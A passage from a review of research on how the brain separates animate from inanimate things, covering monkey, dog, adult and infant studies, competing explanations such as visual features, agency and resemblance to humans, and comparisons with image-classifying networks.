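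It is uncertain whether monkeys have a comparable large-scale layout in the area that Kiani and colleagues studied. Neurons with similar preferences tended to lie within about a millimetre of each other, and clusters with the same preference were scattered over the region. The researchers recorded only about 300 to 350 neurons per monkey, too few to draw a detailed map.

A map can also be misleading if the activity changes quickly. Rogers, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy*, recorded from electrodes on the underside of the left anterior temporal lobe in eight patients awaiting surgery. The patients named line drawings of animate and inanimate things. A classifier could distinguish the two groups from about 200 milliseconds after a drawing appeared until the recordings ended at 1.64 seconds. But a classifier trained on activity at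 200 milliseconds soon failed on later activity, and the researchers had to train new ones because the pattern that carried the information kept changing. Further back in the temporal lobe, the code was more stable. An fMRI map of animate and inanimate regions therefore describes the back of the ventral pathway better than the front, where averaging over seconds can hide the distinction.

### Two groups or a continuum

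People, dogs and hammers are all easy to classify as animate or inanimate. Even if the brain represents animacy as a matter of degree, an experiment that used only such clear cases could produce two neat clusters.

Whether a region's activity appears to divide animate from inanimate things can depend on the choice of pictures. Suppose the activity varies along a single line, with a hammer at 0, a dog at 9 and a person at 10. The gap between 0 and 9 looks like a boundary. If a ladybird at 2, a fish at 5 and a duck at 7 are added, the widest gap shrinks to 3. Clustering by average distance would still produce a tree that splits into two groups at the top, but the ladybird would be grouped with the hammer.

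Connolly, Guntupalli and colleagues looked for such a continuum in their 2012 paper *The Representation of Biological Classes in the Human Brain*. They scanned people looking at two primate, two bird and two insect species. The response patterns in ventral visual cortex formed a continuum from primates to insects, and insects partly activated areas that normally respond to inanimate objects. The experiment had no inanimate category, though, so it could not directly compare responses to insects with responses to objects.

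In *The Animacy Continuum in the Human Ventral Vision Pathway* (2015), Sha, Haxby and colleagues showed participants pictures of ten animal species, chosen to range from high to low animacy, and two kinds of artefact. The main axis of variation in brain responses ran from the most animate species to the artefacts, with the least animate species closest to the artefacts. On the cortical surface, this axis followed the familiar gradient from lateral to medial. Sha and colleagues found no evidence of a division into two groups and suggested that earlier studies had seen one because of their choice of pictures.

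This criticism applies less well to the monkey study by Kiani and colleagues, which included less typical animals. At least 78 of its pictures showed insects, fish or reptiles, though nearly five times as many pictures in the named animate categories showed people, birds, mammals or parts of them. Only about 6% of all the animate pictures fell outside the animate branch of the tree, so even if all of those showed insects, fish or reptiles, more than half of the 78 must have fallen inside it. However, insects other than butterflies did not form a clear group, and a tree cannot show whether the boundary is a sharp gap or just the widest gap in a gradient.

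Animacy is still the largest source of variation in Sha and colleagues' data, but it varies along a continuum instead of splitting into two categories. Explanations of the continuum differ. According to Thorat and colleagues, both an animal's typical visual features and its perceived agency contribute to it. Many of the animate pictures in the founding experiments showed faces or bodies, and selectivity for these cannot be separated from selectivity for animacy using a set made up largely of faces, bodies and objects. *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space* reports that selectivity for faces and bodies matches the time course of animal taxonomy but not that of animacy, which suggests that face and body selectivity and animacy are partly separate dimensions.

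### Dogs

Monkeys are closely related to humans, so the similarity between them may come from a common ancestor. Dogs are more distantly related to humans. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* (Boch, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes brain scans of 15 pet dogs and 40 people. The dogs were trained to lie still in the scanner without restraint. Both species saw photographs of dogs' and humans' faces and bodies, inanimate objects such as toys, and scrambled versions of the pictures.

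The researchers used one five-minute run to find the voxels in each dog and person that seemed to respond preferentially to faces or bodies, and a second run to measure those voxels' responses, so that chance fluctuations in the first run would not count as evidence. Dogs had three regions that responded more to faces and bodies than to objects, and another that responded most to bodies, but none that responded most to faces. People had separate regions for faces and for bodies, even when the researchers repeatedly drew random groups of 15 people to match the number of dogs. Dogs' early visual cortex did not respond more to animate things, so a general increase in attention is unlikely to explain the stronger responses in the other regions.

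The ancestors of dogs and humans separated more than 90 million years ago. According to Boch and colleagues, the neocortex of the last common ancestor consisted mainly of primary and secondary sensory areas, so the higher visual areas of the two species must have evolved independently. If so, the similarities between these areas are a case of convergent evolution, though both species could have inherited an older mechanism outside the cortex that shaped the two cortices in similar ways.

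The experiment supports only limited conclusions about animacy because its only animate pictures were of dogs and people, the two species that matter most to a pet dog. It included no insects, fish or plants. Dogs may distinguish familiar social partners from toys rather than animals from objects in general. They also live among the same people and things as their owners. The experiment shows a similar preference in two distant lineages, but it doesn't establish that animacy is the largest division in the dog's visual cortex.

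### How far monkeys generalise

Morfoisse, Pajot and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of abstract representations in humans and non-human primates*, tested whether brain activity generalises from photographs to drawings, simple cartoons and written words. They used 96 images of faces, bodies, animals, plants, objects and places, and recorded from two monkeys with electrode arrays. A classifier trained to tell the six categories apart from the monkeys' responses to photographs could also classify responses to drawings and, less well, to cartoons, but it succeeded mostly with faces and failed on words.

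The same preliminary report includes an analysis of one person's fMRI data. The first principal component, the single dimension that accounts for the most variation, separated faces, bodies and animals from objects, plants and places. It did so for words as well as pictures, so visual resemblance to an animal can hardly explain all of the separation in that person's brain. The comparison with monkeys is indirect, because the researchers tested the monkeys on six separate categories and did not report whether the monkeys' first component was animacy. Half the images in the human analysis showed animate things, which favours animacy, and a result from one person needs repeating.

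Monkeys can learn to use the distinction. In experiments from 2026, three rhesus monkeys dragged pictures on a touchscreen into one of two boxes, one for animate and one for inanimate things. Within a week they chose correctly about 90% of the time, where chance was 50%, and they also did well with new pictures. Their mistakes tended to involve unusual examples, such as a roast chicken, which the researchers had classed as inanimate, or a coiled snake. Pictures that were harder for the monkeys also tended to be harder for people, though the correlation was moderate.

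The monkeys could also sort cartoons and silhouettes, which seems at odds with the weak generalisation that Morfoisse and colleagues found, but the tasks were different. The trained monkeys had days of practice at a single two-way distinction, while the other monkeys just looked at the screen as researchers tried to decode six categories from their brain activity. A brain can contain enough information for an animal to learn a rule even if that rule does not stand out in the brain's responses before training.

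Animacy was also not unusually easy to learn. The monkeys learned to separate natural from artificial things, humans from monkeys, and tools from electronic devices at a similar pace. They did not learn to separate objects associated with Western culture from those associated with Eastern culture. Animacy was the first of these rules they learned, so they might have learned it faster had it come later. Still, the experiments give no sign that animacy is special in monkeys' learning, and they did not measure which distinction is largest in the brain.

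### Larger and more varied sets of pictures

It is unclear whether animacy would still be the first division across the range of things people normally see. The most direct evidence against this comes from *A Continuous Semantic Space Describes the Representation of Thousands of Object and Action Categories* (2012), for which Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues scanned five people as they watched two hours of film clips containing 1,705 kinds of object and action. The largest dimension they found separated things that tend to move, including both people and vehicles, from static things, such as the sky and cities. But their analysis covered much of the cortex, including areas that respond strongly to motion, so animacy could still be first in ventral temporal cortex.

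Van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, analysed fMRI responses from three people who had seen still photographs, which contain no motion. The photographs came from hundreds of the more than 1,800 object categories in THINGS, a public database. Faces, bodies and scenes continued to evoke highly selective responses in inferior temporal cortex, and the researchers also found previously unreported selectivity for other categories. A few dimensions, mostly related to meaning rather than appearance, predicted how selective the response to each category would be.

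Strong responses to faces and bodies would be expected if animacy were the main division, but also if the cortex had specialised for faces and bodies without grouping all animals together. Van Dyck and Dobs's ranking measures how selective the response to each category is, but does not measure how much of the variation lies between animals and everything else. To compare that share with the shares for size, motion and other properties, researchers would need to analyse the whole set of responses and vary the proportion that are responses to animals.

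## Whether the cortical division tracks life, agency or animal appearance

Animals are alive, move by themselves and seem to have goals, but they also have curved bodies, limbs, eyes and fur. Any of these traits could explain why animals and objects evoke different patterns in ventral temporal cortex. Being alive is unlikely to explain it alone, since fruit and vegetables grouped with inanimate things in the scans by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. Researchers mostly disagree about whether the cortex responds to how animals look, to their apparent ability to think and act, or to their resemblance to people.

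### Visual features

Ventral temporal cortex might simply respond to shapes and textures common in animals. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes a 2018 test of this idea by Long and colleagues, who used pictures called texforms. A computer program distorted photographs of animals and objects, keeping their local texture and coarse form but removing clear contours and three-dimensional shape. People could no longer identify the animals and objects, but the texforms evoked the same large-scale layout of animate and inanimate preferences in the cortex as recognisable pictures do.

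The layout therefore does not depend on recognising a dog as a dog. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* (Kramer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can sort texforms into animals and objects without being able to identify them, so the layout might still depend on some impression of an animal. The cortex could be responding to the texture and form themselves or to a vague sense of "animal" that people get from them.

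If visual features were the whole explanation, animals and objects with the same features should evoke the same response. Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016), in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, arranged eight animals and eight objects in four sets, each with two animals and two objects of roughly the same shape. A snake was paired with a rope, for example, and a ladybird with a computer mouse. All the photographs were grey and had the same brightness and contrast. The analysis covered 17 people, who looked at the photographs in a scanner and pressed a button when the same kind of thing appeared twice in a row.

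The researchers also tested whether the shapes matched by asking other people to find the odd one out in a display of 16 pictures, 15 of which showed the same thing. The longer people take to find a snake among ropes, the more alike snakes and ropes look, so the researchers measured visual distance as one divided by the search time. They repeated the experiment with outlines alone and with small patches of texture. Within each set, an animal looked no more like the other animal than like the objects, on average.

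They then modelled the distance between two brain patterns as a weighted sum:

d_brain(i, j) = β₁ d_visual(i, j) + β₂ d_category(i, j) + error

Here d_category is the category model's distance, 0 within a group and 1 across groups. If β₂ is positive, an animal and an object evoke patterns that differ more than their appearance would predict. Visual distance predicted brain distance across much of the visual cortex. Category added to this prediction in parts of ventral and lateral visual cortex, and it still did in some of these areas when the model included outline and texture separately.

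Regions that responded more to animals or to objects in a standard comparison did the same for the matched pictures. The difference was statistically significant for six of the eight pairs and narrowly missed significance for the ladybird and the computer mouse. Responses to the snail and the bun did not reliably differ. Proklova and colleagues suggest that this may be because people often come across empty snail shells.

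These results do not rule out every visual explanation. A snake has eyes and a rope doesn't, and people must use something in the picture to tell them apart. Proklova and colleagues accept that features too subtle to affect search times could contribute. They also cite experiments in which spoken words for large objects activated the medial part of ventral temporal cortex more than words for animals did, both in sighted people and in people blind from birth. The difference can therefore develop without sight, but the region also processes shapes learned through other senses, so the words might bring shapes to mind.

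The texform and matched-pair experiments are compatible. Typical animal textures and forms are enough to produce the layout, and some of the difference between animals and objects remains when their shapes and textures match. The matched pictures evoked a weaker difference than the unmatched ones in the standard comparison, but the two parts of the experiment also used different animals and timing, so it is harder to say how much of the difference remains.

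### Agency

Thorat and colleagues tried to find out why some animals evoke more animate-like patterns than others. Mammals are easy to recognise as animals, and people also tend to credit them with thoughts and feelings, so either property could explain why they evoke more animate-like patterns than insects. The two properties don't always vary together. A dolphin and a trout may be about equally easy to classify as animals, but people credit the dolphin with a much richer mental life.

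Sixteen people rated 40 animals for thoughtfulness and for feelings. The two sets of ratings agreed as closely as their reliability allowed, so the researchers averaged them and called the result agency. They also used two methods to measure how easily a picture can be classified as an animal. In the first, they trained a linear classifier on the last layer of VGG-16 and calculated how far each picture lay on the animate side of the boundary. In the second, they trained a classifier on search times from an odd-one-out experiment like the one with snakes and ropes.

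They then chose 12 of the 40 animals so that agency was almost unrelated to the network's measure. They scanned the brains of 17 people looking at pictures of these animals, and used another linear classifier to score how animate the brain pattern for each animal was. On average, reptiles and insects fell on the inanimate side of the classifier's boundary. The table gives the correlations between these brain scores and the other measures.

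| Measure | Correlation with brain scores (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|
| Ease of classification, from the network | 0.16 |
| Ease of classification, from search times | 0.26 |
| Agency | 0.30 |
| Agency, after removing both visual measures | 0.23 |
| Visual measures, after removing agency | 0.12 |
| All three measures together | 0.37 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.39 |

Agency and ease of classification therefore each contribute independently. Thorat and colleagues conclude that the two properties fully explain the continuum, because the combined model came close to the noise ceiling. That conclusion is too strong, because the ceiling was so low that a third influence could have gone undetected.

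Ease of classification contributed most towards the back of ventral temporal cortex and in neighbouring occipital areas, while agency contributed most further forward. There may be two separate representations of animals, or a visual representation may gradually become more conceptual from back to front.

A visual area's response to something as abstract as a capacity for thought is puzzling. The front of the region may not be purely visual, or it may receive signals from areas that people use to reason about other minds. Simple geometric shapes can evoke responses like those to animate things if they move as though they had intentions, which is hard to explain by animal shape or texture.

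However, agency may be partly visible in a still picture. Thorat and colleagues trained a regression to predict agency ratings from the last layer of VGG-16. For the 12 animals, which were left out of training, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.61, compared with a ceiling of 0.79. VGG-16 had learned only to name objects in photographs, so features useful for naming animals also indicate how much thought people attribute to them. The experiment therefore shows that agency contributes something beyond the features that make something easy to classify as an animal, but it cannot rule out that this contribution is visual.

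Agency might also be a proxy for similarity to humans. People rate humans highest on thought and feeling, and the animals they rate highly tend to resemble humans in other ways. Thorat and colleagues acknowledge that the cortex may be organised around this similarity.

### Resemblance to human faces and bodies

Ritchie and colleagues (2021), in *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex*, argue that this similarity is visual. A monkey's face looks more like a human face than a lizard's does, so it should activate face-selective cortex more strongly. Averaged over many animals, such responses would look like a scale from less to more animate, even if nothing in the cortex represented animacy or biological kinship.

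Ritchie and colleagues tested this with fMRI, using pictures of animals' faces and bodies, and of plants as the inanimate category. One model divided animals from plants, another divided faces from bodies, and a third ranked the animals by an intuitive taxonomy, from mammals close to humans to more distant classes. A separate group of people judged how much each face or body looked like a human one. In the cortical areas selective for faces and bodies, these judgements accounted for most of what the taxonomy had seemed to explain. The researchers conclude that taxonomy is not a separate organising principle of visual cortex.

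They also compared the models with several networks trained to classify images. In the preprint, the networks' distances correlated strongly with people's judgements of human resemblance. For most networks, the distances correlated negatively with the model that divides animals from plants, which means that an animal and a plant were typically closer together than two animals or two plants. This could happen if a network separated faces from bodies more than it separated bodies from plants, because that model predicts that every face is close to every body. A network can therefore appear to have a human-centred scale of animals without separating the same pictures into animate and inanimate.

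Reviewers of the preprint by Ritchie and colleagues for the journal *eLife* raised several objections, the most serious being that animals that look like people also tend to be like people in other ways. A chimpanzee has a humanlike face and, in most people's view, a humanlike mind. The pictures were not chosen to separate these kinds of resemblance, so judgements of visual resemblance may partly reflect agency or taxonomy. The strong correlation with the networks suggests that the judgements reflect visual features, but it does not rule out the other influences.

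Another reviewer objected that the researchers had focused on areas selected for their response to faces, bodies or objects. Faces and bodies would matter a great deal there, while a broader scale of animacy might be visible only over a larger area of cortex. A third pointed out that the division between animals and plants still explained some of the brain data after the analysis had accounted for taxonomy and the face–body division. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that taxonomy organises these areas, but weaker reason to doubt that animacy does. The timing evidence in *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space*, from the electrical activity of 25 people's brains, supports the same conclusion.

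### Several properties at once

So far each experiment has separated two or three properties. Jozwik and colleagues tried to separate five: being alive, looking like an animal, having agency, having mobility and being unpredictable. A thing either has or lacks each property, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Eleven people thought of examples for 29 of them, and another 26 people rated 300 pictures of these examples on the five properties. A search algorithm then selected 128 pictures whose five ratings were as independent as possible. The highest correlation between any two properties was 0.36, compared with 0.64 for pictures chosen at random.

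Nineteen people then looked at the pictures while researchers recorded the electrical activity of their brains, and again in an fMRI scanner. Afterwards they arranged the pictures on a screen by similarity. They rated the five properties last, so that the ratings could not influence the other measurements.

All five properties helped explain how people arranged the pictures. Being alive accounted for about half of the explainable variance in these arrangements, but it explained no significant variance in the fMRI data. Agency contributed mainly in higher-level visual areas, while mobility and unpredictability contributed in both lower-level and higher-level ones. Jozwik and colleagues suggest that the visual system represents properties that are easier to see than life, and that people infer from these whether something is alive.

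To find the unique contribution of a property, the researchers subtracted the variance that the other four could explain from the variance that all five could explain:

unique variance = R²(all five) − R²(the other four)

In the electrical recordings, animal appearance was the only property that made a unique contribution, between 237 and 301 milliseconds after a picture was shown. It still did so when the analysis also included the first layer of the network AlexNet, a layer that responds to simple features such as edges. This fits the finding by Bracci and colleagues (2019) that ventral temporal cortex does not clearly distinguish a cow-shaped mug from a cow.

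The result for life needs some caution because the ratings for life and agency were still correlated, so agency may have accounted for some of the variance due to life. Agency was hard to test because only three pictures were on the positive side of the scale. All three showed humans (two adults and a foetus late in pregnancy), so an effect of agency is hard to distinguish from an effect of looking human. Surprisingly, mobility explained activity as early as the primary visual cortex. Mobile and immobile things may have differed in ways that AlexNet's first layer did not capture, or people may have paid more attention to the mobile ones.

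The brain patterns in this experiment did not form an animate cluster and an inanimate one. That does not contradict the earlier experiments, which used many clear cases such as dogs and hammers. This experiment used few of them because the researchers wanted combinations that are rare in everyday life, such as things that move but are not alive. The two clusters may exist because the five properties usually occur together.

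Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, used many ordinary pictures instead. They analysed fMRI data from three people who had each seen 8,640 photographs of 720 kinds of thing. They also had ratings of each kind on 15 properties, including animacy, size, naturalness, similarity to a human and ability to move.

The usual map of animate and inanimate preferences appeared in all three people, so it is not a product of small or unusual picture sets. But all 14 other properties also produced smooth maps, and many remained smooth after the researchers removed what the properties shared with animacy. Larger animals evoked stronger responses than smaller ones in areas selective for faces and bodies, whereas Konkle and Caramazza had found in 2013 that size did not matter among animals.

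Comparing the properties is difficult because many of them overlap. If two properties are nearly identical, removing either one from a model costs almost nothing, so neither has much unique variance even if both are important. The researchers therefore calculated how much a property *p* improved the prediction on average when they added it to each possible set *S* of the other 14:

contribution(p) = average over S of [R²(S with p) − R²(S)]

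There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 such sets. Animacy contributed in several regions, but no property dominated everywhere. In areas selective for faces and bodies, the ability to move contributed considerably more than animacy. In the main face area, similarity to a human also contributed considerably.

This weakens the claim that animacy as such is the first division in high-level visual cortex. The coarse map is reliable, but "able to move" describes parts of it better than "animate" does. The ability to move may not explain the map either, because most things with faces and bodies can move, and the analysis did not separate the ability to move from responses to faces and bodies. The ratings also applied to kinds of thing, such as dogs in general, rather than to the particular photographs people saw.

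### Pictures that show an animal one way up and an object the other

Photographs of an animal and an object differ visually even when they are carefully matched. Boger and Firestone avoid this problem in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* by using visual anagrams, which are pictures that look like one thing in one orientation and another when rotated. They used an image generator to make several thousand candidates and kept six that were recognisable both ways. These pair a dog with a boot, a duck with an aeroplane, an elephant with a sofa, a sheep with a car, a rabbit with shoes and a horse with a boat. Rotation does not change a picture's pixels, so the two versions have the same texture, curvature and area.

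In two memory experiments, with 28 people in each analysis, participants saw five of these pictures for one second. After a three-second blank screen, the pictures reappeared with one replaced, and participants had to click on the new one. They were more accurate when an animal replaced an object, or the reverse, than when the category stayed the same. For example, they noticed more often when a rabbit became a boot than when it became a dog, although the boot and the dog were the same picture. The difference was 3.7 percentage points in the first experiment and 4.7 in the second. Nobody had mentioned animacy, and it was irrelevant to the task.

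In the search experiments, participants saw a target picture for one second and then had to find it among six pictures. They were 108 milliseconds faster, on average, when the target was an animal among objects or an object among animals than when all six pictures were of the same kind. These participants had matched the pictures to labels beforehand, which might have drawn attention to the pictures' meaning. In another experiment without the labels, the advantage was 124 milliseconds. When participants only had to say whether the target was present among five pictures, the advantage was 94 milliseconds if they had matched labels beforehand and 79 if they had not.

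Rotation changes some things, such as whether a picture is tall or wide. To check whether this explained the results, Boger and Firestone replaced the pictures with featureless blobs that had the same overall proportions and orientation. In an analysis of 145 people, the advantage was 76 milliseconds for the anagrams and 2 milliseconds for the blobs, and the latter was not significantly different from zero.

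A similar test used words to check whether the advantage came from thinking about what the pictures mean rather than from seeing them. The words "dog" and "boot" did not produce the advantage, although the same people again showed it for pictures. This rules out the idea that any cue to an animal's name is enough. It may not rule out meaning altogether, because people may grasp the meaning of several pictures at once more easily than the meaning of several words.

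The blobs are also an incomplete control, because they preserve the outer proportions of a picture but not its internal edges, whose angles change with rotation. One reviewer raised a related concern about how the parts of a picture are arranged on the retina. Boger and Firestone reply, correctly, that rotation does not change how the parts are arranged relative to each other. But orientation can still affect how people see a shape, since a square turned by 45 degrees looks like a diamond, as another reviewer observed.

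The strongest objection is that all six animals are natural and all six objects are man-made, so the experiments would have given the same results if people were distinguishing natural things from artificial ones. Boger and Firestone accept this, but reply that their main aim was to show that vision is sensitive to some high-level property beyond shape and texture, and that naturalness would also qualify. They propose a test with rocks and lakes, which are natural but inanimate. If people responded to rocks as they do to dogs in these tasks, naturalness would be the better explanation, and if they responded as they do to boots, animacy would be.

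Boger and Firestone conclude that the visual system represents animacy itself, but they measured accuracy and reaction times, not brain activity. Their results show that attention and memory are sensitive to animacy or something close to it. They cannot show whether ventral temporal cortex is responsible, or whether its response to a picture is more animal-like when the picture looks like a dog than when it looks like a boot. Scanning people while they look at the anagrams would test this directly. The six animals are also all mammals or birds, so the experiments did not test whether an insect would be treated as an animal.

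### What a network should share with the brain

These accounts make different predictions about artificial networks. If the cortical division comes from texture and shape, any network that learns the regularities of photographs should develop a similar division, with or without labels. The division should remain in texforms and shrink for animals and objects that look alike, such as a snake and a rope. It should also appear well before the last layer. *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* used one layer of a network at a time to simulate responses in the cortex. The first layer did not group the pictures by category. By the fourth, non-biological objects had separated from biological objects and background scenes, and from the tenth to the nineteenth, all three formed separate groups. Such a match would show that brains and networks pick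 up the same visual regularities, but not that either represents animals as such.

If agency matters as well, a network trained on still photographs should match the back of ventral temporal cortex better than the front. A network that has also learned from text, where people describe what animals think and do, should match the front more closely than one trained only on photographs. This is less certain because agency ratings have been predicted successfully from VGG-16, but that prediction depended on a regression that gave extra weight to the useful features. A comparison without this reweighting would test whether a dolphin and a trout are far apart in the network's own distances.

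The face-and-body account predicts that the cortex arranges things on a scale of resemblance to humans, perhaps with no boundary between animals and everything else. Human brains have an obvious reason to specialise in human faces and bodies. A network should do so only if its training pictures or labels encourage it, so its scale should depend on how many people and humanlike animals appear in them. If several properties matter independently, networks should match the brain better on some than on others. A network might match it on animal appearance but not on mobility, since still photographs contain no movement.

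If the brain represents animacy beyond all these visual features, and a network shares that representation, rotating a visual anagram so that it shows a boot instead of a dog should move it from the animate side of the network's representation to the inanimate side. Rotating almost any photograph changes a network's response, so a change alone would prove little. To be evidence of a shared representation, the change would have to be in the same direction for all the pairs, and absent when researchers rotate pictures that show the same thing either way up.

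## Which distinctions appear first in infants and during network training

Most experiments on adults measure which division is largest. Researchers have to study developing brains and networks in training to find out which appears first. Two-month-old infants know no words and have seen little of the world, so if their visual cortex already separates animals from objects, neither language nor long experience can be the reason. Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether learning from examples is enough to produce broad distinctions before narrow ones.

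### Brain scans at two and nine months

O'Doherty and colleagues scanned awake infants, which is difficult because small movements spoil the data. Of 130 two-month-olds, 101 gave usable data. Many of the infants came back at nine months, when 44 gave usable data, and 17 adults served as a comparison. The infants watched pictures that doubled in size over three seconds while nursery rhymes played. They saw three pictures from each of 12 categories: cats, birds, squirrels, crabs, rubber ducks, towels, dishware, food, trees, fences, shopping carts and supermarket shelves. The study compared the animals with everything else, including trees, which are alive but counted as inanimate.

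The table shows how well three simple models matched the pattern of similarities in high-level ventral cortex. For the first two models, the researchers controlled for simple visual features such as elongation and colour.

| | Two months | Nine months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals against everything else | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| Large objects against small ones | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |
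| Each picture against all the others | 0.169 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.907 |

The animacy division is present at two months, and about three-quarters of its later growth happens by nine months. Cleaner data from older participants cannot explain most of this growth, because the noise ceiling rises by less than a quarter while the correlation more than triples.

But animacy did not clearly come first. At two months, the infants' brains grouped pictures of the same kind, such as the three cats, about as strongly as they grouped animals, and also distinguished individual pictures. The models have different numbers of tied distances, so small differences between their correlations mean little. But if the brain began with a single broad division and added finer distinctions later, those distinctions should have been much weaker than animacy at two months.

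The choice of pictures probably favoured animacy. O'Doherty and colleagues scanned adults viewing a larger set and selected pictures of things that evoked strong, clearly separable responses and fitted known principles of the ventral pathway. The same 17 adults were used in the comparison, so the adult correlation is probably too high. The infants' data were not used to choose the pictures, but pictures that evoke clearly separate responses in adults are more likely to reveal the adult division in infants than a random sample of what infants see.

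The researchers labelled the rubber duck as animate on their maps because of the brain data. But the design had four kinds each of animals, small objects and large objects, and that count is right only if the duck is a small object. If the researchers also counted it as animate in the animacy model, they used the same data to define and test the model.

Infants' visual areas do not mature in strict order from simple to complex. High-level ventral cortex can evidently distinguish pictures before the lateral occipital cortex does. In adults, the lateral occipital cortex responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones, but at two months its responses showed almost no consistent pattern (reliability 0.03, compared with 0.96 in adults). The scanner's signal there was about as clean as in early visual cortex, so O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that the region does not yet distinguish the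 pictures.

The researchers also ran the 36 pictures through three versions of AlexNet, an eight-layer network: one with random weights, one trained on labelled photographs, and one trained without labels. Training improved the match with the brain at every age, and high-level ventral cortex most resembled the deep layers. The version trained without labels gave similar results to the one trained with them, and some of its layers matched infants' brains better than adults'.

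Infants' brains therefore contain features that a network can learn from photographs alone. Infants could have learned these features in two months, or evolution could have supplied them, and O'Doherty and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The comparison used the distances between all the pictures at once, so it cannot show that infants and networks share the animacy division in particular.

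### What infants look at

Spriet, Abassi and colleagues (2022), in *Visual object categorization in infancy*, showed infants two pictures side by side and measured how long they looked at each. They used the difference in looking time as a measure of how different the pictures seemed to the infants, assuming that infants divide their attention more evenly between things that seem alike. Half of the pictures showed the faces or bodies of people and animals, and the rest showed large and small objects, both natural and artificial.

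At ten months, animacy was the only one of six category models that fitted the looking times. By 19 months, the distinction between humans and other animals also fitted, as did a model with all eight categories. Four-month-olds looked longer at whichever picture was larger, more compact or less elongated. The researchers then tested another 24 four-month-olds with pictures that all covered the same number of pixels. This time, animacy was the only category model that fitted.

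O'Doherty and colleagues cite ten months as the age when animacy begins to affect infants' looking, but this second experiment suggests it can have an effect at four months. The age gap between animacy's effects on the brain and on behaviour may therefore be smaller than it seems.

Looking times are an imperfect measure of categories because infants have preferences. Ten-month-olds looked at animate things for an average of 2.04 seconds and at inanimate things for 1.60 seconds. An infant who just likes looking at animals will look unevenly at an animal and an object shown together, which this method counts as a large distance between the two. A liking for faces might also contribute. A model that separated faces from everything else narrowly missed significance in the second group of four-month-olds (p = 0.066), and the group was too small to rule out an effect of faces.

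Older experiments with different methods also found broad categories first. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* describes how Quinn and Johnson showed two-month-olds a series of cats, then a new cat beside another animal. The infants showed no reliable preference, which suggests they had not formed a category of cats. Other two-month-olds, who had seen various mammals, did distinguish a new mammal from furniture. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* reports that 18-month-olds playing with toys touched animals and vehicles in separate runs but did not separate dogs from horses. By 30 months, children could make such finer distinctions.

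Infants' behaviour provides better evidence than their brain scans that broad distinctions appear before narrow ones. Both findings could be correct if infants' brains contain fine distinctions that do not yet affect what infants look at or touch.

### The timing of infants' brain responses

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *The Development of Global-Level Categorization*, Peykarjou, Hoehl and Pauen (2024) recorded EEG from 69 infants aged 4, 7 or 11 months while showing them six pictures a second. Every fifth picture was a living thing among non-living ones, or the reverse. If an infant's brain distinguishes the two categories, it should produce a response that repeats with every fifth picture.

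The infants' brains did so at all three ages. The response over the back of the head averaged 0.32 microvolts, compared with 0.09 for scrambled pictures that kept only simple visual properties. The evidence comes mainly from group averages, because fewer than a third of the four-month-olds individually showed a significant response.

In an earlier experiment with animals and furniture, infants' response to intact pictures was not reliably stronger than their response to scrambled ones until 11 months. Peykarjou and colleagues see this as evidence that infants form broad categories before narrower ones. But animals are animate and furniture is not, so an infant with a general animacy division should distinguish them too. The later experiment used more varied pictures, and this variety may have mattered more than the breadth of the distinction.

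*The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (Yan, Tung and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method with 45 infants aged 3 to 15 months. At 3 to 4 months, the only category-specific response was a weak one to cars. Reliable responses to faces first appeared at 4 to 6 months, and to limbs and corridors at 6 to 8 months. Faces and limbs both belong to animate things, so a general animacy division should have produced responses to both at about the same age. The results better fit a separate specialisation for faces.

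They also seem to conflict with the rich categories that O'Doherty and colleagues found at two months. But O'Doherty and colleagues showed infants each picture for three seconds in the scanner, while Yan and colleagues showed each one for less than a quarter of a second. Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo (2026), in *Slow vision as a developmental feature*, estimate from EEG experiments with 160 infants that categorising objects takes seven times as long at four months as in adulthood, and three times as long at nine months. Some of the infants in the faster experiment may have needed more time. Scalp electrodes also blur together activity that a scanner can separate.

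In *Visual category representations in the infant brain* (2022), Xie, Hoehl and colleagues showed 40 infants aged 6 to 8 months pictures of toys, headless bodies, houses and faces for two seconds each. A classifier could distinguish the four categories from the infants' EEG signals starting about 250 milliseconds after a picture appeared, compared with about 70 milliseconds in adults. It could distinguish pairs of categories on the same side of the animate–inanimate boundary as well as pairs on opposite sides, so infants of this age have more than a broad division. The infants' responses matched only the middle layers of VGG-19, a network trained to name objects, while the adults' responses matched layers at every depth.

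Infants may perceive only broad categories at first because their vision is too slow to work out details. Hochmann and colleagues imitated this slow vision by showing adults pictures at faster and faster rates. At 12 and 30 pictures a second, the adults' brain activity resembled the third to fifth layers of AlexNet less closely, but it still matched the simpler features of earlier layers. If slow vision is the reason, the order in which categories appear depends on how fast the brain works rather than on what it has learned. However, an adult brain under time pressure only roughly imitates an infant's.

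### People who have never seen

Even two-month-olds have had some visual experience, so researchers have scanned people blind from birth or early childhood to find out whether the cortical division can develop without vision.

*Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* describes a 2009 study in which Mahon and colleagues found the usual medial-to-lateral layout for artefacts and animals in people born blind. They suggested that inborn connections with other brain regions produce this layout, although critics have questioned how specific the preferences are.

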